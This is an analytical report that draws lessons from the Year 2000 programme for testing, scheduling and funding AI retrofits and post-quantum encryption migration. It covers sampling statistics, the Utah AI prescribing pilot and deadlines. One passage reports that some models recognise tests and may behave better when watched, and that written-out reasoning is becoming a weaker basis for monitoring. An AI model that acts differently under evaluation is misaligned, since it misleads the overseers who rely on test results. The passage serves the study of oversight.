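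By then the remaining mistakes were more ordinary. The DoD Inspector General's *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report* (1999) lists 40 discrepancies between the February figures and the reports behind them. Staff made 36 of these errors while copying numbers by hand on a tight deadline. The auditors did not think the errors distorted the overall picture.

An organisation could check its AI retrofit in the same way. Suppose the owners of 150 integrations all report that their logs and stop controls work. Someone from another department picks 30 at random, triggers each stop and looks for the log entries. If six fail, about 30 of the 150 would probably fail, though with such a small sample the true number could be half that or nearly twice as many. The owners of the other 120 would then have a reason to check their controls before the next sample.

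### Why an AI test has no clock to set forward

A model's behaviour is harder to test than a stop control, because no single change to the model's surroundings will reveal its faults.

Running a test once was normally enough for a Year 2000 program, but a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If a model misfiles a particular insurance letter once in every 20 attempts, a tester who tries the letter once has a 95% chance of seeing the right answer. Even if the tester tries it ten times, there is still a 60% chance that every answer will be right.

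An insurer also cannot test the model on every letter a customer might write, but it can follow Mills's advice and use a random sample of real ones, which gives a fair estimate of how well the model handles ordinary letters. The sample would probably include no letters from people trying to deceive the model, so the insurer would have to write those itself and keep inventing new ones.

Even a good estimate may stop being valid when the provider updates the model.

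Finally, some models recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer models more often remarked that they were in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result will overstate how well it behaves in use. Payroll programs in 1999 didn't have this problem, because they behaved the same way whether or not they were being tested. Some monitoring systems look for this change in a model's behaviour by examining the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but the institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for monitoring.

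Deployers can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work by using realistic names, files and interruptions. They can also check a sample of the real decisions the model has already made. The model is less likely to have treated those cases as tests, though it may still have predicted that somebody would review them.

### What 500 correct prescriptions would show

Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Human oversight loosens in stages:

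1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find no errors in all 500 cases. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases will often get through 500 without one. If *p* is the true error rate and the cases are independent, the chance of 500 correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)^500. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give this result only 5% of the time:

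(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The table shows how high the failure rate could still be after clean records of different lengths.

| Cases reviewed without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
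| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the physicians found one mistake among the 500, the highest plausible error rate would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It may be acceptable for acne creams, since the wrong one will usually cause irritation or do nothing, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill a patient at the wrong dose. Keeping the list of treatments short therefore protects patients as much as the review does, and it works from the first patient.

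The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error, but they may check less carefully after approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row. If they notice only four out of five errors, finding none in 500 prescriptions would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 0.75%.

Another assumption is that future patients will resemble the first 500. Suppose only five of them have a rare skin condition that makes one of the creams unsuitable. Five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that group. Even with an excellent overall figure, the company would have to find more patients with the condition or test the system on invented cases to learn more.

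The weekly sample is mainly useful for finding large changes. Suppose the system treats several hundred patients a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 1%. Each week's sample would have an 18% chance of containing an error. The physician would need 15 weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the update instead made a quarter of the prescriptions wrong, the first sample would almost certainly reveal it.

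### When to test again

Year 2000 teams had to retest a system when somebody changed it or something it relied on. The same rule applies to an AI integration, but more things can change, and the deployer may not hear about all of them.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider has released a new version of the model | A new sample of ordinary cases, the rare cases that matter most, and attempts to mislead the model |
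| The vendor or deployer has changed the model's instructions or the files it can search | The tasks that the change could affect, and a smaller sample of the others |
| The integration has gained a permission or a connection to another system | The limits, approvals, logs and stop control, followed from one end to the other |
| A new kind of customer or document has appeared | A sample from the new group |
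| Staff have reported a serious error, or the monitoring results have shifted | The case that went wrong, repeated many times, and others like it |
| Nothing, as far as the deployer knows, but an agreed date has passed | A small sample, in case somebody changed the system without saying so |

Each retest should include some old cases and some new ones. The old cases show whether the system can still do what it did before, which is how Year 2000 teams caught repairs that had broken something else. New cases are needed because if a vendor keeps adjusting its product to pass the same 500 letters, the score will eventually be a poor measure of how the product handles other letters.

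The person who decides whether the system has passed should not be someone whose project depends on the result. The Defense Department learned this with its checklists. A small firm could ask someone from another team to repeat 20 of the tests, which would take an afternoon and make it much harder to report tests that nobody had run.

Frequent updates can make it hard to collect a convincing sample. If a service treats 200 patients a month and its provider replaces the model every month, no version will reach 500 cases. Even if a version made no errors in its 200 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The deployer could ask the provider to keep each version available for longer, or test the new version on old cases before switching. Reviewing 500 cases at three minutes each takes 25 hours, so a physician would spend 300 hours a year reviewing twelve updates.

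## Setting deadlines, funding the work and reporting progress

Someone has to pay for the physician's 300 hours, and without a deadline a manager can always put the reviews off until next quarter. Year 2000 teams could not do that because they knew when unrepaired systems would fail. They could work back from that date to set a deadline for each phase.

### Counting back from January 2000

In its 1997 guide, GAO gave agencies an "Immovable Deadline and Fixed Schedule". Testing would take more than a year, so agencies had to finish repairs by mid-1998, leaving about 18 months to test the systems and return them to service. The government's later target of March 1999 left nine months to spare. Some systems had less time. A budgeting program, for example, could fail three months early because the federal budget year 2000 began on 1 October 1999.

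A Year 2000 team could not postpone its deadline the way managers of an ordinary software project can postpone a launch, so time lost in an early phase had to come from a later one, usually testing. Suppose an agency needs 12 months for repairs and 13 for testing. If it finishes its assessment in June 1997, it can finish testing in July 1999, with five months to spare. If it finishes the assessment in February 1998, it has only ten months for 13 months of testing, and must find more people, test less thoroughly or leave some systems unrepaired. GAO warned agencies that they might have to defer or cancel new systems to free staff and money for the Year 2000 work.

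Much of the government was already late. At the end of August 1997, 12 of the 24 major agencies, which accounted for about 70% of the expected cost, were still working on their assessments. They had ten months left to finish both the assessments and the repairs.

### From 21% to 99.9%

The result was far better than this start suggested. OMB reported that 21% of mission-critical systems were compliant in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. Part of that increase came from shortening the list of systems, so the number of compliant systems is a better guide to the pace of the work than the percentage. Both measures include some early reports of compliance that were false.

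| Period | Net increase in compliant systems | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 1997 | about 700 | about 115 |
| November 1997 to August 1998 | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| August 1998 to February 1999 | about 1,350 | about 225 |
| February to December 1999 | about 1,120 | about 110 |

At the 1997 rate, agencies would have reached their final total in about August 2000, eight months late. They avoided the delay by nearly doubling the rate in the six months from August 1998.

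Some of that acceleration would have happened without any extra pressure. A system normally counted as compliant only after testing, so a team could work for 18 months without adding to the number of compliant systems. A schedule like GAO's would therefore produce a rush of finished systems shortly before the March 1999 target.

### Reports, grades, money and staff

Pressure on the agencies increased. From 15 May 1997, the major agencies had to report their progress to OMB every quarter. According to GAO, OMB also asked 41 smaller organisations for information in the spring of 1998 and later told nine of them to report quarterly.

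Congress used these reports in public. Horn's subcommittee held the first hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and then began grading agencies on report cards. In its report on the lessons of the effort, GAO cites a count of more than 100 congressional hearings within four years. The Department of Energy told GAO that highly visible measures such as the report cards got its senior managers' attention and motivated them. Grades are easy to understand, and a department head who has to explain a failing grade to a committee is likely to ask about the repairs before the next hearing.

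GAO had also advised each agency to appoint a Year 2000 manager and form a council of executives who could settle disputes about priorities. Several agencies said they began to improve when their most senior official took charge of the work. In August 1998, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department's leaders to treat the problem as a major threat to military readiness, and the department later described the order as a turning point. The head of the agency that ran Medicare also made compliance the agency's top priority after GAO criticised its slow start.

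In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. The federal government spent $8.5 billion on Y2K in total, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned*. OMB reviewed each agency's request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. Koskinen said the money helped agencies pay for needs they discovered late. The Treasury said that without the money and the freedom to move its own funds, it would not have made some of its critical systems compliant.

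Agencies also needed programmers. From March 1998, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal staff, let them rehire retired employees without the usual cut in pay or pension. It also relaxed limits on overtime pay and let agencies pay groups of staff retention bonuses of up to 10% of salary, or 25% with its approval. The Treasury said such incentives largely solved the staffing problem at the IRS. OMB gave more credit to automated tools, which it said had removed the fear of a shortage.

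### How the Federal Aviation Administration caught up

The FAA had one of the worst starts. GAO found in January 1998 that, besides its incomplete inventory, the agency had no central management of the work, no overall strategy for repairing and testing its mission-critical systems, and no schedule. It had appointed a programme manager the previous July, but that had evidently not been enough.

The FAA then set up a strong programme office to guide and oversee its divisions and its aviation industry partners. With less than two years left, the office had to finish listing systems, decide how to repair each one and set dates for the work. By September 1999, GAO judged that the agency had made excellent progress.

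It still had some failures at the date change. A system that warns of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can be dangerous during landing, stopped at eight sites for about two hours. At ten minutes past midnight Greenwich time, a contractor's weather display began dating its data 2010. It rejected new data from the National Weather Service and did not properly update 13 of the stations that brief pilots.

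The FAA said that none of its problems affected safety, service or capacity, but GAO pointed out that the wind-shear failure could have affected flights in severe weather. Good weather helped, but this was still a remarkable recovery for an agency that had no schedule two years earlier.

### What the record cannot show about cause

The emergency funds cannot explain the federal effort's early progress. Half of the mission-critical systems were already compliant by August 1998, and Congress did not approve the funds until October. The funds may have mattered a great deal afterwards, and the dates do not rule out a role for hearings and grades.

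The evidence for the other measures is weaker than the confident accounts suggest. The major agencies faced the same deadline, hearings and reporting rules at roughly the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. With only 24 agencies, comparing those that narrowly failed with those that narrowly passed would give a result that was mostly chance. Managers also had a strong reason to speed up as January 2000 approached, with or without a report card.

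Most of the accounts also came from people who had taken part. GAO drew its lessons from agencies' documents, whose validity it did not assess, and from a meeting of 22 people from Congress, the executive branch and the private sector. GAO had issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on the problem, so it was partly judging its own advice. Koskinen never wrote the personnel strategy GAO requested, but GAO recorded the request as "implemented" because other actions had much the same effect.

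GAO also suggested that Congress consider creating a chief information officer for the whole government, arguing that Y2K had shown the value of central leadership. OMB replied that its own deputy director already had the necessary powers. The history can support either position, because OMB ran the reporting and a presidential council led the wider effort.

The records show that several badly delayed agencies recovered after someone senior took charge, and that frequently published progress figures made delays hard to hide. Both measures are therefore sensible to copy, although nobody can say how much each contributed.

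### Legal deadlines for AI

The Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000 was fixed, but legislators can postpone the dates on which AI laws take effect, and they have done so repeatedly. The EU originally planned to apply most of its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. It later postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, after the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Colorado's legislators postponed the start of their 2024 law on high-risk AI from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

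A delay may be justified, since a company cannot easily meet an unfinished standard, but each delay rewards those who waited. Suppose two firms sell software that ranks job applicants. One hires testers in 2025 to be ready for August 2026, and the other does nothing. After the postponement, the first has paid for 16 months of work that the law did not yet require. Both firms then have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

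The EU rules also leave out many of the systems that would need a retrofit. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was already on the market when the rules take effect is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that has used the same CV-ranking software since 2025 could keep using it without meeting the Act's logging or oversight requirements. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

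This spares companies from rebuilding products they designed under older rules. It also gives them a reason to leave an old system alone, or to argue that a change is not significant. If a vendor replaces the model inside its CV-ranking software, applicants may get different rankings even though the interface looks the same. The Act might apply to that software only if the replacement counts as a significant change in design.

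### Administrative deadlines and waivers

M-25-21 gave American agencies until April 2026 to apply OMB's seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. Because an agency can grant itself waivers, it could keep running an AI system without some of the practices after the deadline and still comply with the rules.

For that reason, a single compliance percentage would reveal little. Imagine an agency with 100 high-impact uses. It applies all seven practices to 70 of them, grants waivers for 20 and switches off the other ten. The agency could report any of three results:

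- All 100 uses comply with the memorandum.
- Of the 90 uses still running, 78% follow the practices.
- Of the original 100, 70% follow the practices.

Each statement is true, but a useful quarterly report would give all the underlying counts, the reason for each waiver and the date when the agency will reconsider it.

Voluntary agreements can be looser still. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. Without a deadline, a company that has not started work cannot be considered late, and nobody can plan a schedule back from the due date.

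### When a provider retires a model

Model retirement is the closest thing AI deployers have to the Year 2000 deadline. A provider announces the day it will withdraw a model, and any program that calls the model after that day gets an error. On 14 April 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the preview version of GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July, which gave customers 91 days to switch.

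Suppose an insurer gets 90 days' notice for the model that sorts its claims letters. It could count back as follows:

1. **Day 90:** the old model stops working.
2. **Day 75:** the insurer switches to the new model, leaving 15 days in which it can switch back.
3. **Days 45 to 75:** both models sort the same letters, and claims handlers examine every disagreement.
4. **Days 15 to 45:** programmers adjust the instructions and test the new model on old cases.
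5. **Days 1 to 15:** the insurer finds every program that uses the old model and chooses a replacement.

An insurer without an inventory could easily spend a month on the last item, which would probably leave a month less for testing. Any program it misses will stop on day 90.

Model retirement dates are less firm than the Y2K deadline because the provider can change them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and removed it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. A deployer can ask for more time but cannot count on getting it.

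These dates also require only a change of model. A programmer may meet one by editing a single line of settings, without testing the new model or adding a log. But the insurer has to open the program and test it anyway, so adding the missing controls then takes little extra work. The table compares the kinds of date.

| Date | Who can change it | What an organisation can do instead of the work |
|---|---|---|
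| 1 January 2000 | Nobody | Use a contingency plan |
| EU rules for high-risk AI, December 2027 or August 2028 | EU legislators | Hope for another delay, or keep an older system unchanged |
| M-25-21's minimum practices, April 2026 | OMB, or an agency's chief AI officer case by case | Get a waiver, or stop using the AI |
| A provider's retirement date for a model | The provider | Switch to a new model without adding controls |
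| Paris Call | No date to change | Carry on as before |

### Replacing encryption without knowing the danger date

A serious AI failure may have no set date. The move to new forms of encryption is a useful test of whether a large retrofit can work without one.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key, a step called key establishment. Digital signatures show who sent a message or made a software update. The usual methods for both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster, could break these methods. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with methods that should resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

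Nobody knows when a quantum computer able to break current encryption will exist. According to OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), none is yet known to exist, but one may arrive in the coming decade. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) cites predictions of 10 to 20 years. The size of machine required is also uncertain. According to Daly (2026), in *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*, experts used to think it would need millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but researchers at the California Institute of Technology cut the estimate this year to between 10,000 and 20,000. IBM expects to reach that range as early as 2029 or 2030. The machine's arrival could also go unnoticed, because a spy agency that had one would be unlikely to announce it.

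Attackers need not wait for the machine before stealing data. They can copy encrypted files now and read them later, so an owner has to count back from a date it can only guess:

latest safe start = year the machine arrives − years the data must stay secret − years the migration takes

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and its migration will take five. The hospital should have started in 2015 if the machine arrives in 2035, or in 2025 if it arrives in 2045. It is late either way, so the experts' disagreement about the date makes no practical difference to it. The date matters a great deal to a shop whose migration also takes five years but whose payment data loses its value after three, because the shop could start in 2027 if the machine arrives in 2035 and in 2037 if it arrives in 2045.

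### Target dates and progress

Governments have responded to the uncertainty by setting their own dates. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for American federal systems (Mondaq, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A White House executive order from June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, brought the date forward by four to five years for the most important systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees a separate timetable for systems that handle secret or military information, which it summarised in October (NSA, 2026).

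| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for national security systems must be able to use quantum-resistant methods |
| End of 2027 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, completes a trial on some of its own systems |
| By 2030 | Agencies phase out national security systems that cannot use the new methods |
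| End of 2030 | Other federal systems of high value or impact use them for key establishment |
| End of 2031 | The same systems use them for digital signatures |
| 2035 | Agencies complete the remaining federal systems, depending on risk and the products available |

Many of the arrangements for the federal post-quantum migration resemble those of the Year 2000 programme. Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead its migration, and its plan was due by 22 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, the plans must include milestones and estimates of money and staff. The White House also ordered officials to propose, by 19 December, a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation that would require covered contractors to meet the standards by the end of 2030. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST published advice in October on which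 systems to move first.

The order provided no money and depends on whatever funds Congress makes available. OMB tells agencies to combine the work with planned purchases and upgrades. That should save money, but a system with no upgrade planned before 2032 will miss the target unless someone pays for the work separately. OMB therefore wants agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that cannot use the new methods.

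Progress has been slow. GAO examined 24 major agencies and found that none had fully carried out three preparatory practices it had drawn from OMB's guidance. Agencies lacked experts in cryptography, procedures for listing where they used it and estimating the cost of replacing it, and plans for testing. The timing makes these findings less damning. The audit predates the new order, because it is the public version of a restricted report from September 2025, and the agencies had more than five years left, while those that were behind in August 1997 had 28 months. But the agencies GAO examined lacked the same things whose absence had delayed the FAA.

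Companies appear to be at a similar stage. Mark Horvath, an analyst at Gartner, told Daly that only about 15% of the companies working with the firm had taken the threat seriously, set aside money and started. Gartner's clients may not be typical, and the firm sells advice on such projects. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found that suppliers were already shipping products with the new key exchange but lagged on those with the new signatures, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). That fits the government's decision to allow an extra year for signatures.

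### How AI changed the urgency

In late November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new methods. The company found it with Claude models that it has not released, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the regular structure of lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which two of NIST's main standards depend.

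The attack is nowhere near practical. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks would need much less computing and are still out of reach. The result matters because, if designers enlarged the standards in one particular way, security would increase much more slowly than experts had believed. The current standards grow in a different way, but CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. The group also mentions separate attacks that use a mathematical result from OpenAI and need no quantum computer, but these are only slightly faster than the slowest kind of search.

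CIRG recommends that organisations not wait for better standards, because most still use encryption that could be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack needs. Waiting to avoid the new attack would leave them exposed to this larger risk for longer.

The NSA (2026) drew the same conclusion on 2 December. It urged owners of national security systems to speed up their shift to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing recent disclosures by leading AI companies as well as the existing quantum threat. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined it in calling for a fast move. However, EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

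The findings changed the job more than its deadline. A team that replaces its encryption method may have to replace it again, possibly because an AI system finds a new weakness. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility as the measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one method. OMB wants agencies to name the method in a settings file instead of writing it into the program, so that an administrator can change it without new software. CIRG suggests combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

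Horvath warned that a successful attack would require "a complete rethink" of basic computer systems. An organisation that has built one method into hundreds of programs is more likely to need that rethink than one that can switch methods by changing a setting. Some equipment will be hard to update in either case. The NSA notes that the method a device uses to check its own built-in software may be impossible to update after purchase, so it wants buyers to demand the new methods now.

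An organisation can also schedule an AI retrofit around its purchases, because it already knows many of the dates. From next January, an insurer could refuse any new AI integration that lacks a usable log and a tested way to stop it. It could add both to each existing integration when the contract comes up for renewal or the provider retires the model, whichever comes first. For an agent that can make payments, it should set a much earlier date and name the executive who has to explain any delay. The board should see any request the executive makes for an extension, along with the number of integrations that still have no working way to stop them.

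## Judging whether the Year 2000 effort was worth its cost

A board that pays for an AI retrofit will eventually ask whether it got its money's worth. Governments and companies faced that question in January 2000, after they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on Y2K and very little had gone wrong. In *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mussington (2002) describes a continuing debate over whether the work prevented catastrophic failures or people had overstated the danger from the start. The debate never really ended, partly because hardly anyone collected the evidence that could have settled it.

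### What failed in January 2000

Repairs and contingency plans were separate defences. If a system failed, the repair work had missed or caused the fault, but a good contingency plan could still prevent harm. The American cases in the table come from GAO's January 2000 testimony and September 2000 report, and the British case comes from Thomas.

| What failed | Why repair had not prevented it | What limited the harm |
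|---|---|---|
| A ground station that processed satellite intelligence | A faulty repair caused the failure | Backup procedures, until the station fully recovered on 3 January |
| Wind-shear alerts at eight airports | The FAA missed the fault | Staff restarted the systems, and the weather was not severe |
| 50,475 Medicare claims with dates in 1900 or 2099 | Most came from healthcare providers that had not upgraded | Medicare's contractors sent the claims back |
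| A bank's electronic link for Medicare payments | The bank's software had an error | Contractors sent diskettes by overnight mail, and at least $50 million arrived a day late |
| Benefit programmes in Guam | The replacement systems were not ready | Staff processed the benefits by hand |
| More than 470,000 duplicate card charges | Over 7,000 merchants had not installed an upgrade | Card companies stopped settling the merchants' payments until they did |
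| Screening for Down's syndrome in Sheffield | Nobody found the fault | Nothing, until a health visitor became suspicious |

Guam's contingency plans worked as intended. The FAA had no backup for its wind-shear alerts, so it was lucky with the weather.

The Medicare figure is small for a programme that handled about 800 million claims a year. The 50,475 claims had arrived from 872 submitters by mid-February, and were roughly one in 2,000 of the claims Medicare would normally receive in that time. One contractor had corrected about 11,000 of the 50,475 itself. The agency in charge, which did not want contractors to change claims without the providers' agreement, told it to stop.

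The Sheffield failure did far more harm. Nine hospitals used a pathology program that had worked for ten years but, from January 2000, miscalculated women's dates of birth. The chance of a baby having Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the program put some women in too low a risk group, and staff told them they needed no further tests. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, a figure that also appears in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*. No contingency plan could help, because nobody knew the program had failed until the health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had been born with the condition.

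Smaller failures are harder to count. The US government's reporting centre asked agencies, states and industries to report a status of green, yellow or red, depending on whether they could still provide their normal service. An organisation that fixed a fault within an hour could report green without mentioning it. Koskinen said at the time that some companies were probably having glitches and not reporting them. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) gives figures from a conference of Y2K managers held later that month: 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones. Nobody could have hidden a disaster such as a national blackout, but because small faults could go unreported, nobody can say how many the repair teams missed.

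### Whether the quiet of 1999 was a warning of overspending

Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had published his doubts in 1999, sets out a detailed case against the effort in *The Y2K scare*. He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, but argues that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the rest only if they failed. He also argues that they had enough evidence by early 1999 to choose this approach.

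Quiggin argues that failures should have been spread over 1999 and 2000, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 and many programs handled future dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Doubling that count of zero gave Quiggin a best estimate of no critical system failures in 2000, even if repair work had stopped.

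Zero was a sensible single guess for the number of critical failures in 2000, but the evidence allowed a range. Suppose 8.6 critical failures were expected across 1999 and 2000, 35% of them in 1999. The expected number for 1999 would be 0.35 × 8.6 = 3, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−3, or about 5%. A quiet 1999 was therefore just about compatible with an expected five or six critical failures in 2000. Quiggin's argument is strong against predictions of general collapse but weaker against predictions of isolated failures like that of the ground station.

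The usual reply is that 1999 was quiet because repair teams had already fixed the problems. Thomas gives examples of the problems they found. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks could not have produced a payroll. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same test in mid-1998, and its computers shut down the reactor. Visa discovered that 10% of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a while.

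These are good examples of prevention, but people repeat them because they are dramatic. A result from the food company Kraft is more useful because it includes the systems that had nothing wrong with them. Kraft tested 832 controllers in its factories. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. That is 0.4% of all the controllers tested. Any of the three could have forced Kraft to stop a process and destroy food, because it could not sell food without being sure it was properly cooked. So the tests were worth doing, even though so few controllers were faulty.

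In its final report, the President's Council cited surveys in which over 70% of companies said they had experienced Y2K glitches before the date change. The public had noticed almost none of them. Some people took this as evidence of how widespread the problem was, and the Council believed it also showed that companies could fix most faults without inconveniencing anyone. That supports Quiggin's case for repairing faults as they appeared. But a company that found a fault in 1998 could take a week to repair it, and might have had less time in January 2000 if ten other systems had failed on the same morning.

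### Small firms that did little

The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys suggested that many were not ready. Few reported trouble in January. The Council explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin responded that these firms had, in effect, followed the policy of fix on failure, and that it had worked.

Anderson had reached a similar conclusion before the date change, based on Cambridge's survey. He wrote that the average small business owner who had done nothing had probably acted rationally, since most small firms could go back to manual accounts overnight. Robin Guenier, the head of Taskforce 2000 and a leading campaigner for repairs, partly agreed. He wrote in a March 2000 article that small organisations faced simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed the computer.

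The duplicate card charges are the best evidence on the other side. The supplier of the merchants' software said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade, but over 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not installed it. Their customers' cards were charged more than once for the same purchases. Waiting did the merchants very little harm, because much of the trouble fell on customers and card companies.

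Even so, 7,000 merchants were a tiny share of American small businesses, and more than 5,800 of those merchants had fixed their systems by 19 January. On this evidence, fix on failure was a reasonable policy for most small firms, except those whose errors would affect other people before the owner noticed.

### Why Italy had so little trouble

Italy is Quiggin's strongest example, because it was a rich, heavily computerised country that seemed to have ignored the problem. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the deadline, the head of that body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, Taskforce 2000 advised British travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year. Italy then had no more trouble than Britain.

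Defenders of the effort offered three explanations. One was that countries such as Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that a country with older computers should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old programs. His argument is convincing for Italy, but the explanation works better for Russia and its neighbours, where staff could often run equipment by hand. Kazakhstan reported that workers at one power station had been running equipment by hand since 1 January, with 250 devices to control at every power unit.

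Another explanation is that late starters copied the early ones. Thomas argues that by the time they began, suppliers had corrected their products and repair tools had become cheap. Umpleby adds that only six to eight companies made the control systems that caused most concern in power and water networks, so a late starter could look up which models were faulty and check only those. Quiggin objects that this contradicts the official advice that owners had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy too.

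A country of Australia's size could probably have saved money by starting later and checking less. But not every country could have done that, because somebody had to test the equipment first. Waiting also looked risky in 1997, when forecasters expected repairs to become more expensive.

The third explanation was that Italian companies had done far more than their government. According to Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, the widely repeated figure of £1.6 million for Italy's spending covered only the running cost of the government's co-ordination office, and left out the billions that departments and businesses had spent. Umpleby reports that when Italy's co-ordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time, and nobody had informed the government.

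Some of this evidence is second-hand, but Thomas quotes estimates by International Data Corporation that also show substantial spending in Italy. These estimates cover only 1999. The number of telephone lines is a rough substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody knew.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
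| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy is therefore not an example of a rich country that did nothing. It spent about half as much per line as the United States in 1999, and probably less than half over the whole period, since American work started earlier. Italy had about as little disruption as the United States, which suggests that the last part of the American spending prevented few serious failures. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the first part, because Italy had apparently paid for that too.

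### Why sceptics had little to gain

Hardly anyone in authority argued for doing less. To explain this, Quiggin looks at the position of a manager who had to choose. He doesn't think consultants' lobbying explains it, because the consultants took advantage of a fear that already existed.

| The manager's choice | If serious failures followed | If little happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | The manager had done everything possible | The repairs got the credit |
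| Leave most systems alone | The manager got the blame, and perhaps a lawsuit | The organisation saved some money |

Managers had little reason to leave systems alone, because doing so risked their careers for a saving that mostly went to someone else, while repairing everything was safe whether or not the danger was real. Quiggin argues that the threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, particularly in the United States, because American juries had little sympathy for organisations that knowingly accepted a small risk. The date error was also simple enough for any juror to understand. He thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why the English-speaking countries did the most, since they share a legal tradition in which people often sue over negligence. News and worries also spread faster between countries with a common language.

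GAO counted only 95 Y2K lawsuits, but managers in 1998 had to act on what they feared. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalls that lawyers were telling finance and telecommunications companies not to exchange Y2K information with competitors. The fear of lawsuits therefore made a cheaper response harder, because it encouraged each company to check everything itself rather than learn what others had already checked.

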